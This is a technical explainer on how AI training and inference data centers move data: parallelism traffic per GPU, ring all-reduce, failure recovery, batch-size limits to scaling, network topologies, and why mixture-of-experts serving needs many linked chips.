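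Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself. SpaceXAI installed about 110,000 GB200 chips first, then 110,000 GB300s and then at least 220,000 more. A run on the 121,000 chips calculated for GPT-6 Astra would use a little over a quarter of these 440,000, leaving the rest for other work.

A site's capacity therefore sets the maximum size of a run it can hold on its own. Its actual runs may be smaller, and developers can connect several sites for a larger run.

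Developers rarely publish how many chips they used in a single run. Meta's figure of 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few that are well documented. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. That would be about three times as many chips as Meta used, if the whole cluster worked on that one model.

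## What do the chips in a training run send each other?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the full layout of Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B. The 16,384 H100s formed 128 replicas of 128 chips. Each replica was a pipeline of 16 stages. Each stage held about eight of the model's 126 layers and used tensor parallelism to split them across the eight GPUs of one server. For most of the run, a training step covered 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens, or about 16.8 million tokens, so each replica received 16 texts. Each GPU did about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, so a step took about 6.2 seconds.

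### One step, link by link

A step begins with the text, which is tiny. A replica's 131,072 tokens take up about half a megabyte.

The forward and backward passes then cause traffic inside each replica. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. With tensor parallelism, the eight GPUs have to add up their partial results after each part. This takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass, so each GPU sends:

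tensor parallelism, bytes per layer = 4 × 2(N − 1)/N × tokens × bytes per row

Here N is the number of chips in the group, and a row is the 33 kilobytes of activations for one token. In an all-reduce, each chip sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data, and the ring method below shows why. With eight GPUs and 131,072 tokens, each GPU sends 30 GB per layer, or 240 GB for a stage of eight layers. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink, so sending the 240 GB takes about half a second. Over the scale-out network, at 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) per GPU, it would take 4.8 seconds, which is most of the step.

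Between servers, the pipeline sends activations forward and their gradients back over the scale-out network:

pipeline parallelism, bytes per stage boundary = 2 × tokens × bytes per row

This comes to 8.6 GB per replica at each boundary, or 1.1 GB per GPU if the eight GPUs of a server share the sending equally.

At the end of the backward pass, the replicas combine their gradients, again over the scale-out network. Each GPU exchanges data only with the 127 GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other replicas. The optimizer then updates the weights.

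| Traffic | Link | Sent per GPU per step | Time at full link speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | NVLink, within a server | 240 GB | 0.5 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | Scale-out network, within a replica | 1.1 GB | 0.02 s |
| Data parallelism | Scale-out network, between replicas | 12.7 GB | 0.25 s |

### The gradient exchange

Each GPU holds a 128th of the model, about 3.2 billion parameters, so its share of the gradient is 6.3 GB at two bytes per number. GPUs usually combine gradients this large with a ring all-reduce. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Meta built for its newer clusters.

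The N chips form a ring, and each one divides its gradient into N pieces. In the first round, every chip sends one piece to its right-hand neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each chip has the complete sum for one piece, which is the result of a reduce-scatter. In another N − 1 rounds, the finished pieces travel around the ring until every chip has all of them, which is an all-gather. Each chip has then sent 2(N − 1) pieces:

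data parallelism, bytes per chip = 2(N − 1)/N × gradient bytes

Each of four chips with 4 GB of gradients would send six 1 GB pieces, or 6 GB in total. As N grows, the factor approaches 2, so a chip in a run with 1,000 replicas sends only 11% more than a chip in a run with 10.

According to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), if N chips sum a number by passing on partial sums, they need at least 2(N − 1) messages to give every chip the total. At least N − 1 messages are needed before any chip has the full sum, and each of the other N − 1 chips then needs at least one more. Network switches that do the addition themselves can roughly halve the load on the chips.

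For Llama 3.1 405B, the factor is close enough to 2 that each GPU sends about 12.7 GB per step. This takes 0.25 seconds at 400 Gb/s. At 1 Gb/s, a typical speed for a fast home connection, it would take about 100 seconds, and a ten-week training run would take about three years. Latency matters much less. A ring of 128 chips needs 254 rounds, which add less than a hundredth of a second at 30 microseconds each.

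The real exchange was somewhat larger, because Meta summed the gradients in 32-bit numbers for accuracy. The reduce-scatter moved about 12.7 GB, and the all-gather of the updated 16-bit weights moved another 6.3 GB. The total of 19 GB takes 0.38 seconds at 400 Gb/s, which is only 6% of the step.

### Sending while computing

A transfer slows training only if the chips have nothing to compute in the meantime. GPUs can send data while they calculate, so developers try to schedule both at once, a technique called overlap.

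The gradient exchange is well suited to overlapping with computation because the backward pass starts at the last layer. That layer's gradients are ready first, and a GPU can send them while it works on earlier layers. However, each GPU usually adds up the gradients from all its texts before exchanging anything. It then can't start sending until the backward pass for its last text, which leaves less computation to overlap with the transfer.

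Tensor parallelism's communication is harder to overlap with computation because the next calculation needs the combined result. Developers can hide some of the delay by splitting the calculation into pieces and sending the result of one piece while the chip computes another. But sending 240 GB per step is practical mainly because NVLink is fast.

Overlap also takes some computing power away from the model. An H100 has 132 processing units. NVIDIA's standard all-reduce occupies four of them, and Meta's newer version occupies two.

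The idle time in a pipeline is a separate problem. If a replica has p stages and splits its work into m portions, called microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the chips would be idle 48% of the time. Meta reduced the idle time by interleaving, which gives each server several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. If every server held eight single layers from different parts of the model, the idle share would fall to about 10%, but data would cross between servers about eight times as often. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that removes the idle time entirely by postponing part of the backward pass, but it needs about twice as much memory.

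### Traffic between experts

Mixture-of-experts models add two all-to-alls in each layer that has experts: dispatch, which sends the tokens out, and combine, which returns the results. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's open-source training software, gives the volume that each chip sends in one all-to-all:

expert parallelism, bytes per chip = tokens × experts per token × bytes per row × (N − 1)/N

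Here, "tokens" counts those that start on that chip, and N is the number of chips that share the experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, sends each token to eight of its 256 experts, and a row has 7,168 numbers. For 4,096 tokens at two bytes per number and 64 chips, the formula gives 462 MB. Sending this at 50 GB/s should take 9.2 milliseconds, and NVIDIA measured 9.16 milliseconds for a test of this size on H100s.

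The table shows how long a dispatch took on different numbers of chips with the standard all-to-all and with HybridEP, NVIDIA's faster version. HybridEP avoids sending duplicate copies of a token between servers.

| Chips sharing the experts | H100, standard | H100, HybridEP | GB200, standard | GB200, HybridEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 ms | 0.66 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.39 ms |
| 16 | 5.77 ms | 1.49 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.58 ms |
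| 32 | 8.06 ms | 3.06 ms | 0.77 ms | 0.61 ms |
| 64 | 9.16 ms | 4.63 ms | 0.93 ms | 0.68 ms |

A server holds eight H100s, so with 16 the standard dispatch has to send data between servers, and it takes more than four times as long. With GB200s, all 64 chips are in the same rack and use NVLink, so the time barely rises.

These delays add up because DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, so each microbatch needs 116 all-to-alls in the forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass. The model also uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the chips have less to compute while they wait. Before any optimization, all-to-all traffic between experts spread over 64 chips took about 20% of training time within a GB200 rack and 40 to 60% across H100 servers.

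NVIDIA hid most of this. On H100s, a faster dispatch program called DeepEP brought the share down to 30–40%. NVIDIA then paired the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so the chips could compute for one while exchanging tokens for the other. After that, the all-to-alls held up training for less than 5% of the time. The transfers still took place, though, and DeepEP occupied 20 of each GPU's processing units, which made the main calculations about 20% less efficient. So a cluster can train a model like this across ordinary servers, but it loses some computing speed and needs a fast scale-out network even when the transfers cause little waiting.

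### One slow chip holds up the rest

If one GPU runs at half speed, the other GPUs in its server wait for it in every layer, the other pipeline stages wait for that server, and the other 127 replicas wait at the end of the step. Such slow GPUs, called stragglers, are hard to find because every GPU in the cluster appears to have slow communication. Salpekar and colleagues look for the GPU that spends the least time in collectives, since the straggler arrives last and waits the least.

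A failed chip stops the run, and in most training systems all the chips then have to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Meta's Llama run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them caused by confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software bugs accounted for 54 and network switches or cables for 35. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

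Meta's newer figures come from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama run, and 95 to 97% of its time was useful.

At around 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, including over three minutes to set up the connections between the GPUs. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. A mature cluster may do better. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per GPU, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes, and the same restarts would leave 80% of the time for training.

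Meta's solution is to let the replicas fail separately. In a test with 98,000 H100s, engineers divided the GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 each, spread across four buildings. When they shut down one replica, the other 11 paused briefly, then continued without it. The repaired replica copied the current weights from a healthy one and contributed a gradient of zero to its first exchange, which synchronized it with the others. Losing and restoring a replica stopped the whole cluster for about three minutes. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would do useful work 80% of the time. They ran only one short test at full size, but in longer tests on 256 GPUs they found no lasting effect on model quality.

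### Why developers can't keep adding chips

Doubling the number of replicas halves the work each does per step, but each GPU still sends the same amount of gradient data. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, each replica's share fell from 32 texts to 16, which caused the slight drop in utilization. At about 262,000 GPUs, 16 times as many, each replica would have a single text. The arithmetic for a step would take 0.39 seconds and the gradient exchange 0.38 seconds. Worse, the GPUs in a simple 16-stage pipeline would be idle 94% of the time with only one text to process.

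The obvious remedy is to use more text per step. But the gradient from a batch of text is only an estimate of the best direction for the update, and once that estimate is good enough, more text hardly improves it. The point where the returns diminish is called the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use these formulas, where B is the batch size:

text needed = minimum text × (1 + B ÷ critical batch size)

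steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ B)

At the critical batch size, a developer needs twice the minimum text and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch four times as large reduces the number of steps by only 38%, but takes 2.5 times as much text and therefore 2.5 times as much computation.

Developers can also split the model more finely, but this gives each chip smaller matrices (tables of numbers) to multiply. Halving all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip must fetch twice as much data for each calculation. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 spends more time moving data to and from its memory than doing arithmetic when the matrices are smaller than about 900 by 900.

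The last limit is latency. More chips or bandwidth would not raise this limit, because layers and steps have to run one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a matrix multiplication and its communication take at least 9 microseconds, however small they are. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these in sequence for each step, two per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months allows about 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 430 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

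Data movement lowers utilization well before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and searched for the best way to divide the work at each size. They recorded the size at which utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The table shows their results for current and hypothetical hardware. The sparse models are mixture-of-experts models, and the dense ones use all their parameters for every token.

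| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers with InfiniBand | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed everywhere and lower latencies | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and lower latencies | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

Either improvement alone raises the limit for dense models by a factor of 5 to 20, and the two together raise it by a factor of about 2,500. The results depend heavily on the batch size. The main simulations assume that the critical batch size grows slowly, as the 1/6 power of training compute. If it instead grows as about the 1/3 power, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its own models, the limit for dense models on H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

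### What has changed since 2024

The largest training runs used about 10²⁶ FLOP when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about a twentieth of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit for dense models on H100s. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, the rate they used, the largest runs will reach that limit in about two years.

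Newer research suggests that the limit is somewhat higher. Bergsma and colleagues find that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training text, not the size of the model. They cite an earlier fit in which the critical batch size grows with the number of tokens to the power of 0.47. If developers increase text and model size together, it grows with compute to the power of about 0.23, which is between the two rates assumed in the simulations and a little closer to the slower one. For the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, the same fit gives about 36 million tokens per step, twice what Meta used. However, the fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

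The simplified version of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model assumes batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, and its limit grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Meta's batches were already larger than that. Using Llama's 16.8 million tokens and 126 layers makes the limit 11 times as high, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The theory behind these estimates is also disputed. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) questions whether the standard measure of gradient noise reliably indicates the critical batch size of language models. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the classic formula no longer fits current training methods. But it finds that the best batch size grows as the model improves, which would help large runs.

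Hardware has moved partway toward the table's third row, since NVLink now joins 72 GPUs, up from eight. Less has changed between racks. A GPU in a GB300 rack has twice the scale-out bandwidth of one of Meta's H100s, but it also computes more than twice as fast, so bandwidth has not grown relative to compute.

Failures may become a problem sooner than data movement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their simulations and expected them to be manageable. But a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 6.5 million H100s at 40% utilization. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, there would be an interruption every 46 seconds. Even if one replica could fail without stopping the others, replicas would need to recover much faster than they did in Meta's test.

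The simulations also assume that all replicas exchange gradients at every step. Rahman points to newer low-communication methods that relax this requirement. These methods matter most when replicas are at different sites.

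## How are the networks of an AI data center built?

A training data center usually has two separate networks. The backend carries only traffic between accelerators, such as the gradients that replicas exchange at every step. The frontend is an ordinary data center network for everything else, including training text, checkpoints, management commands and user requests. A site that only serves models can often do without most of the backend, but many operators install one anyway.

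### Backend and frontend

Meta trained Llama 3 on one of the best-documented AI data center networks. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that every GPU had its own network card for the backend, and the two CPUs in each server had separate cards for the frontend.

Backend cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. On an ordinary network, the operating system handles every packet sent or received, which takes time. The two common ways to run RDMA are InfiniBand, which needs its own kind of switch, and RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which works with Ethernet switches. Meta chose Ethernet for this network because it could reuse its existing designs and tools and buy from several vendors. Microsoft uses both for its GB200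 and GB300 racks, according to its *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*.

Meta separated the networks because it expected them to change at different speeds and because their traffic has conflicting requirements. Google also separates them. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a network called Virgo that connects Google's newest training chips to each other, and an older one called Jupiter that connects them to storage and other services.

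Even the frontend's large transfers, such as checkpoints, are small compared with backend traffic. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of a checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model as 980 GB, or 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 5.7 TB. That is 2.8 GB for each of the 2,048 servers in Meta's run, which needed to save a checkpoint only occasionally. The eight GPUs in each server sent about 150 GB of gradients and weights over the backend at every step.

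### The path of a gradient packet

In the network that Meta (2024) describes, a GPU sending a piece of its gradient to the next replica in the ring first copies the piece into a buffer in its own memory. The receiving server sends a short clear-to-send message with the size and memory address of a free buffer. A program on the sending server's CPU then signals the network card to start. The data goes directly from GPU memory to the card, without passing through the CPU, and the card cuts it into packets.

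Each packet goes to the switch in the sender's rack, up to a switch that connects the racks, and down to the switch in the receiver's rack. The receiving card writes the packets into the free buffer, and the GPU there copies the data out and adds its own numbers.

There are many equally short paths between two racks, one through each upper switch. Ethernet switches traditionally choose a path with a hash, a formula that gives the same result for every packet of a transfer. This works well for thousands of small transfers, but training has a few very large ones, and two of them can end up on the same link while other links are idle. Meta first tried assigning fixed paths, but congestion still reduced training performance by more than 30% in some cases. As a stopgap, Meta doubled the bandwidth above the rack switches, which was expensive.

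OpenAI and Microsoft now use a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which spreads the packets of one transfer over hundreds of paths. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each packet contains the memory address where it belongs, so packets can arrive in any order. It also contains a list of the switches on its path. Each switch removes its own entry and forwards the packet to the next switch on the list. A tiny message takes about 5.1 microseconds between GPUs on the same switch and 6.5 microseconds through the upper tier.

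In tests on 64 GPUs, standard RoCE reached only about half the possible bandwidth in large all-reduces when each transfer used one connection. Using 16 connections per transfer helped, but MRC was still faster.

MRC also makes failures less disruptive. A broken link between a GPU's network card and its first switch used to end the whole training job, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). With MRC, the card continues on its remaining links. During a run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical transceiver, which converts between electrical signals and light, interrupted four links in quick succession. The job slowed by about 25% for a minute and then returned to full speed.

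### The path of a user's request

A user's prompt arrives from the internet and passes through the frontend switches to an ordinary network card in a server. The server's CPU splits the text into tokens and copies them to the GPUs. The GPUs exchange activations over NVLink while they compute, and the CPU sends each new token back through the frontend. If the model replica fits in one server or rack, no traffic has to cross the backend. Duan and colleagues list inference as a task of the frontend, along with storage and job management.

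An 8,000-token prompt is about 32 kilobytes, which a 400 Gb/s port can carry in less than a microsecond. One GPU in Meta's Llama run sent about 600,000 times as much data over the backend in a single step.

### Switches and links for 65,536 chips

Most backends are fat trees, also known as Clos networks. The chips connect to a bottom tier of switches, which connect to a second tier, and so on. In a full fat tree, every switch below the top has as much bandwidth going up as going down. Any half of the chips can then send to the other half at full speed, which engineers call full bisection bandwidth.

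The fastest Ethernet switches that Araujo and colleagues consider have 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. To connect 65,536 chips with one such port each, an operator needs three tiers:

- **Bottom:** 65,536 ÷ 32 = 2,048 switches, each with 32 links down to chips and 32 links up.
- **Middle:** another 2,048 switches, also with 32 links down and 32 up.
- **Top:** 65,536 ÷ 64 = 1,024 switches, with all 64 links going down.

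This adds up to 5,120 switches. Each of the three tiers has 65,536 links below it, for a total of 196,608. If the operator uses copper cables between the chips and the bottom tier, as Meta did within its racks, the other 131,072 links are optical. Three tiers of these switches can connect at most 65,536 chips at full bandwidth, so a cluster of 100,000 would need a fourth tier.

OpenAI and Microsoft avoid the extra tiers by splitting each 800 Gb/s port into eight 100 Gb/s ports and building eight parallel networks, called planes. The same switch then has 512 ports, and two tiers can connect up to 131,072 chips. That would be enough for the 121,000 chips that a 100-day run of GPT-6 Astra's size needs. For 65,536 chips, each plane has 256 bottom switches and 128 top switches, for a total of 3,072 switches across the eight planes.

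Another way to save hardware is oversubscription, which means giving a tier less bandwidth going up than going down. With a 7:1 ratio in the middle tier, each switch there has 56 links down and 8 up.

| Backend for 65,536 chips | Switches | Links, counted at 800 Gb/s | Bandwidth per chip if all send through the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, full bandwidth | 5,120 | 196,608 | 800 Gb/s |
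| Three tiers, 7:1 below the top | about 3,370 | about 140,000 | 114 Gb/s |
| Two tiers, eight planes | 3,072 | 131,072 | 800 Gb/s |

The eight-plane design needs three fifths as many switches and two thirds as many links as the full three-tier design, with no loss of bandwidth. But it depends on a protocol like MRC to spread each transfer evenly over the planes.

### When oversubscription slows training

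Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 24,000 GPUs in eight zones of about 3,000. GPUs had full bandwidth within a zone, but the links between zones were oversubscribed 7:1. If every GPU had sent its gradients to another zone at once, each would have had only 57 Gb/s, and the exchange would have taken about 2.7 seconds instead of 0.38.

A ring all-reduce can avoid this. One zone has room for about 23 replicas of 128 GPUs. If the ring passes through all of them before moving to the next zone, only about one GPU in 23 sends data out of the zone, and the links between zones have capacity for one in seven. Meta's scheduler used each server's position to place jobs so that as little traffic as possible crossed between zones.

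All-to-alls are harder to arrange this way because every chip sends data to every other chip in the group. Gangidi and colleagues therefore list full bisection bandwidth as a requirement for all-to-alls, while all-reduces, all-gathers and reduce-scatters tolerate oversubscription. Full bisection bandwidth matters more for mixture-of-experts models, unless the developer keeps each group of experts within a zone.

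Meta's next network had more bandwidth between zones. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a backend that covers several nearby buildings, with oversubscription of 2.8:1 both between zones and between buildings. Latency still rises with distance. Compared with latency within a rack, it is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings. The longest links are therefore best suited to data parallelism.

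### Rails and tori

In a rail-optimized network, the GPUs in a server connect to different bottom switches. The first GPU of every server connects to one switch, the second GPU to another, and so on. Each group of GPUs in the same position is called a rail. With 64-port switches, 32 servers of eight GPUs can share a set of eight bottom switches, so each GPU can reach 31 others in the same position without using the upper tiers. To reach a GPU in a different position, it can first pass the data over NVLink to the GPU in that position in its own server.

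This rail layout suits gradient exchanges, which take place between matching GPUs in different replicas. Duan and colleagues cite an analysis of training for models with 175 billion parameters in which 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data. The "rail-only" design proposed in that analysis removes the switches that connect different rails. However, with rails, servers need links to more distant switches, and these links often use optical transceivers instead of copper.

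Traffic from mixture-of-experts models can load the rails unevenly. In *RailWave*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used 32 GPUs to replay traffic based on the training of one such model. In one test, the busiest of four network card positions carried 54% of the data and the least busy carried 7%. Moving data between GPUs within each server before sending it over the network evened out the load.

Google's training chips use a different layout, the torus, which has no packet switches between neighboring chips. In a three-dimensional torus, each chip has direct links to six neighbors, and the last chip in every row connects back to the first. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the chips farthest apart are 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops from each other. Google connects groups of 9,600 chips this way and joins the groups into clusters of more than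 134,000 chips with Virgo, a two-tier switched network.

*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares the three-dimensional torus and the fat tree mathematically. With links of equal speed, the torus finishes a large all-gather about six times as fast, because each chip has six links instead of one. In an all-to-all, many transfers share the links in the middle of the torus, so it takes about s/8 times as long as the fat tree, where s is the number of chips along each side. The two layouts are therefore about equal at 8 × 8 × 8 chips, but the torus takes about twice as long at 16 × 16 × 16.

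McClure and colleagues conclude that the fat tree is usually the better choice unless all-gathers are the bottleneck. They may undervalue the torus for training. Their model leaves out power consumption and physical layout, and they do not separately analyze all-reduces performed as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, which is common for large gradients.

### What an inference site can leave out

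If every replica fits in one server or rack, an operator can leave out the backend and keep only the scale-up links and the frontend. For 65,536 chips, this saves 65,536 backend network cards as well as the switches and links in the table above.

For replicas that need more than one rack, an operator can build small islands without an upper tier of switches. All 512 ports of each switch in the eight-plane design can then connect to chips, so eight switches, one per plane, join 512 chips at the full 800 Gb/s each. For 65,536 chips, the operator needs 128 islands with 1,024 switches and 65,536 links, a third of the switches and half the links of the full eight-plane backend. The islands can serve users independently, but a training run across them would have to use the frontend.

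It is hard to estimate how much money an inference site saves by leaving out the backend. In ITPro's *Why networking is just as important as compute in AI data centers*, Mike Bushong of Nokia, which sells network equipment, calls networking the second-largest item in a data center's budget, after the AI systems themselves. He gives no percentage. The site also still needs a frontend, so it would save only part of the networking budget.

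Many operators accept the extra cost because they want to use the same chips for different jobs. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites for training, but also so that it could move chips between pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). An operator that leaves out the backend network gives up much of this flexibility, and adding one later would mean installing cards, cables and switches in a working data center.

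Serving can also use the backend network. Si and colleagues built Meta's communication software for both training and inference across several servers, and their changes reduced decoding latency for Llama 4 Maverick by 15 to 80%, depending on the setup. Meta (2026) now describes the network as critical for serving as well as training, though some newer serving systems have their own specialized networks.

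Some new chips include backend hardware that operators can't leave out. Meta's MTIA 300, which the company uses for both training and inference, has backend networking built into the chip package, as Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) explain in *HCCL*. An operator can leave out the switches and cables but not the built-in hardware, so an inspector could not tell from that hardware alone whether a site is for training or inference.

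## Why does serving a large mixture-of-experts model take many linked chips?

Eight current GPUs can hold Kimi K3, but its developer recommends deploying it on 64 or more. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert receives only a small share of the tokens, so a small group of chips fetches many weights from memory and does little arithmetic with each. Operators can avoid this by spreading the experts over more chips, but the chips then have to exchange data in every layer.

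### One layer, step by step

Serving systems usually divide the two parts of a layer differently. In the attention part, each chip processes only its own users' tokens and stores only their KV cache. In the expert part, each chip holds a few of the experts and processes tokens from the whole group. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, a token then goes through these steps:

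1. The chip that handles the token's user runs a router, a small network that scores every expert and selects the best few.
2. In the dispatch, that chip sends the token's row of activations to the chips that hold the selected experts.
3. Those chips collect the tokens that have arrived for each expert and multiply them by its weights.
4. In the combine, the results return to the first chip, which adds them up. Each result counts in proportion to the router's score for that expert.

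The next layer needs the combined row, so the group repeats all four steps in every layer that has experts.

If two of a token's experts are on the same chip, the sender can transmit the token's row once, and the receiving chip can add the two results before returning them. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* that traffic therefore depends on how many chips a token visits. They put experts that tokens often select together on the same chip. This placement, combined with adjustments for uneven load, raised throughput by a factor of 1.23 to 1.86 over two standard placements.

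### Why throughput per chip rises

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, shows the effect of spreading the experts. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts and uses 6 of them per token, so an expert receives one token in 64 on average. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 weights. At 4 bits per weight, a set of one expert from every layer takes up about 2 GB.

The table assumes that every chip decodes 256 tokens at a time. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek uses this number for a newer model, V4.1-Flash, with 64 users per chip and four tokens per user. Each user has four tokens because a small helper program predicts three tokens ahead and the model checks those predictions. The last column assumes a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, as in NVIDIA's GB200.

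| Chips sharing the experts | Experts per chip in each layer | Memory for experts, per chip | Tokens per expert | Time to read the experts, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 97 GB | 32 | 12.1 ms |
| 32 | 12 | 24 GB | 128 | 3.0 ms |
| 64 | 6 | 12 GB | 256 | 1.5 ms |
| 128 | 3 | 6 GB | 512 | 0.8 ms |

In every row, each chip does 256 × 6 = 1,536 expert calculations per layer, which take about 2.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers at the chip's 8-bit peak of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In a group of 8, reading the weights takes more than four times as long as the arithmetic, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle most of the time. In a group of 64, reading takes less time than the arithmetic. Going from 64 to 128 chips helps much less, since reading is no longer the bottleneck.

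Spreading the experts over more chips also frees memory on each one. A B200 GPU has about 180 GB, and in a group of 8, more than half of that holds experts. In a group of 64, each chip has 85 GB more for KV caches, so it can serve more users or longer conversations.

A wide group of chips allows large batches per expert with shorter waits than a small group. An operator could get 256 tokens per expert on 8 chips by giving each chip eight times as many users, but the caches would need eight times as much memory per chip. Every user would also wait longer for each token because each chip would have eight times as much arithmetic to do per step. SemiAnalysis writes that wide expert parallelism can considerably improve performance per dollar.

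Prefill has less need for a wide group of linked chips because a single prompt can contain thousands of tokens, enough to give each expert a reasonable batch even on a few chips.

### Ten megabytes per token

The traffic for one token, if all its experts are on other chips, is:

bytes per token = row width × experts per token × bytes per number × layers with experts

DeepSeek-V3 has rows of 7,168 numbers, 8 experts per token and 58 layers with experts. Each number can travel to the expert in 8 bits and return in 16, so the round trip takes 3 bytes:

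7,168 × 8 × 3 × 58 ≈ 10 million bytes

The chips therefore exchange up to 10 MB for each token the model reads or writes. Sending a token to or from the user takes about 4 bytes, so the traffic between chips is up to about 2.5 million times as large.

Sending only one copy to each server lowers this figure. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *Communicate the Change*, calculate the traffic between servers for DeepSeek-V3 on 32 GPUs in four servers. A token can visit at most three other servers, which comes to 5 MB per token even with 16-bit numbers in both directions. A prompt of 131,072 tokens therefore produces about 650 GB of traffic, which takes at least 0.4 seconds to send with a 400 Gb/s connection for each GPU.

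These amounts of data use a large part of a real network's capacity. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025), by the team behind the open-source serving program SGLang, describes a DeepSeek deployment on 96 H100s in 12 servers that produced 22,300 output tokens per second per server, or about 2,800 per GPU. At 10 MB per token, each GPU would send up to 28 GB/s, more than half of what a 400 Gb/s port can carry. The vLLM project reports 2,200 tokens per second per GPU for a DeepSeek model on H200s, so each GPU would send up to 22 GB/s at the same 10 MB per token.

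EchoMoE, a method developed by Liu and colleagues, reduces the traffic further. A token's row changes only gradually from layer to layer, so EchoMoE sends a full row every few layers and only a compressed difference in between. For a 30-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, this cut traffic between servers by 58% and raised throughput by 22.6%. The model's average score on 18 benchmarks fell by 3.8 percentage points, a considerable loss for a commercial service. On slow Ethernet, the method raised throughput by a factor of up to 2.38.

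### Documented deployments

Most large deployments separate prefill from decode and use a different group size for each.

| Deployment | Year | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, minimum units in DeepSeek's technical report | 2024 | 32 GPUs | 320 GPUs |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, DeepSeek's own service | 2025 | 32 GPUs | 144 GPUs |
| DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 | 2025 | 16 chips | 160 chips |
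| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, smallest setup that DeepSeek calls efficient | 2026 | 64 GPUs, in smaller groups | 64 GPUs |

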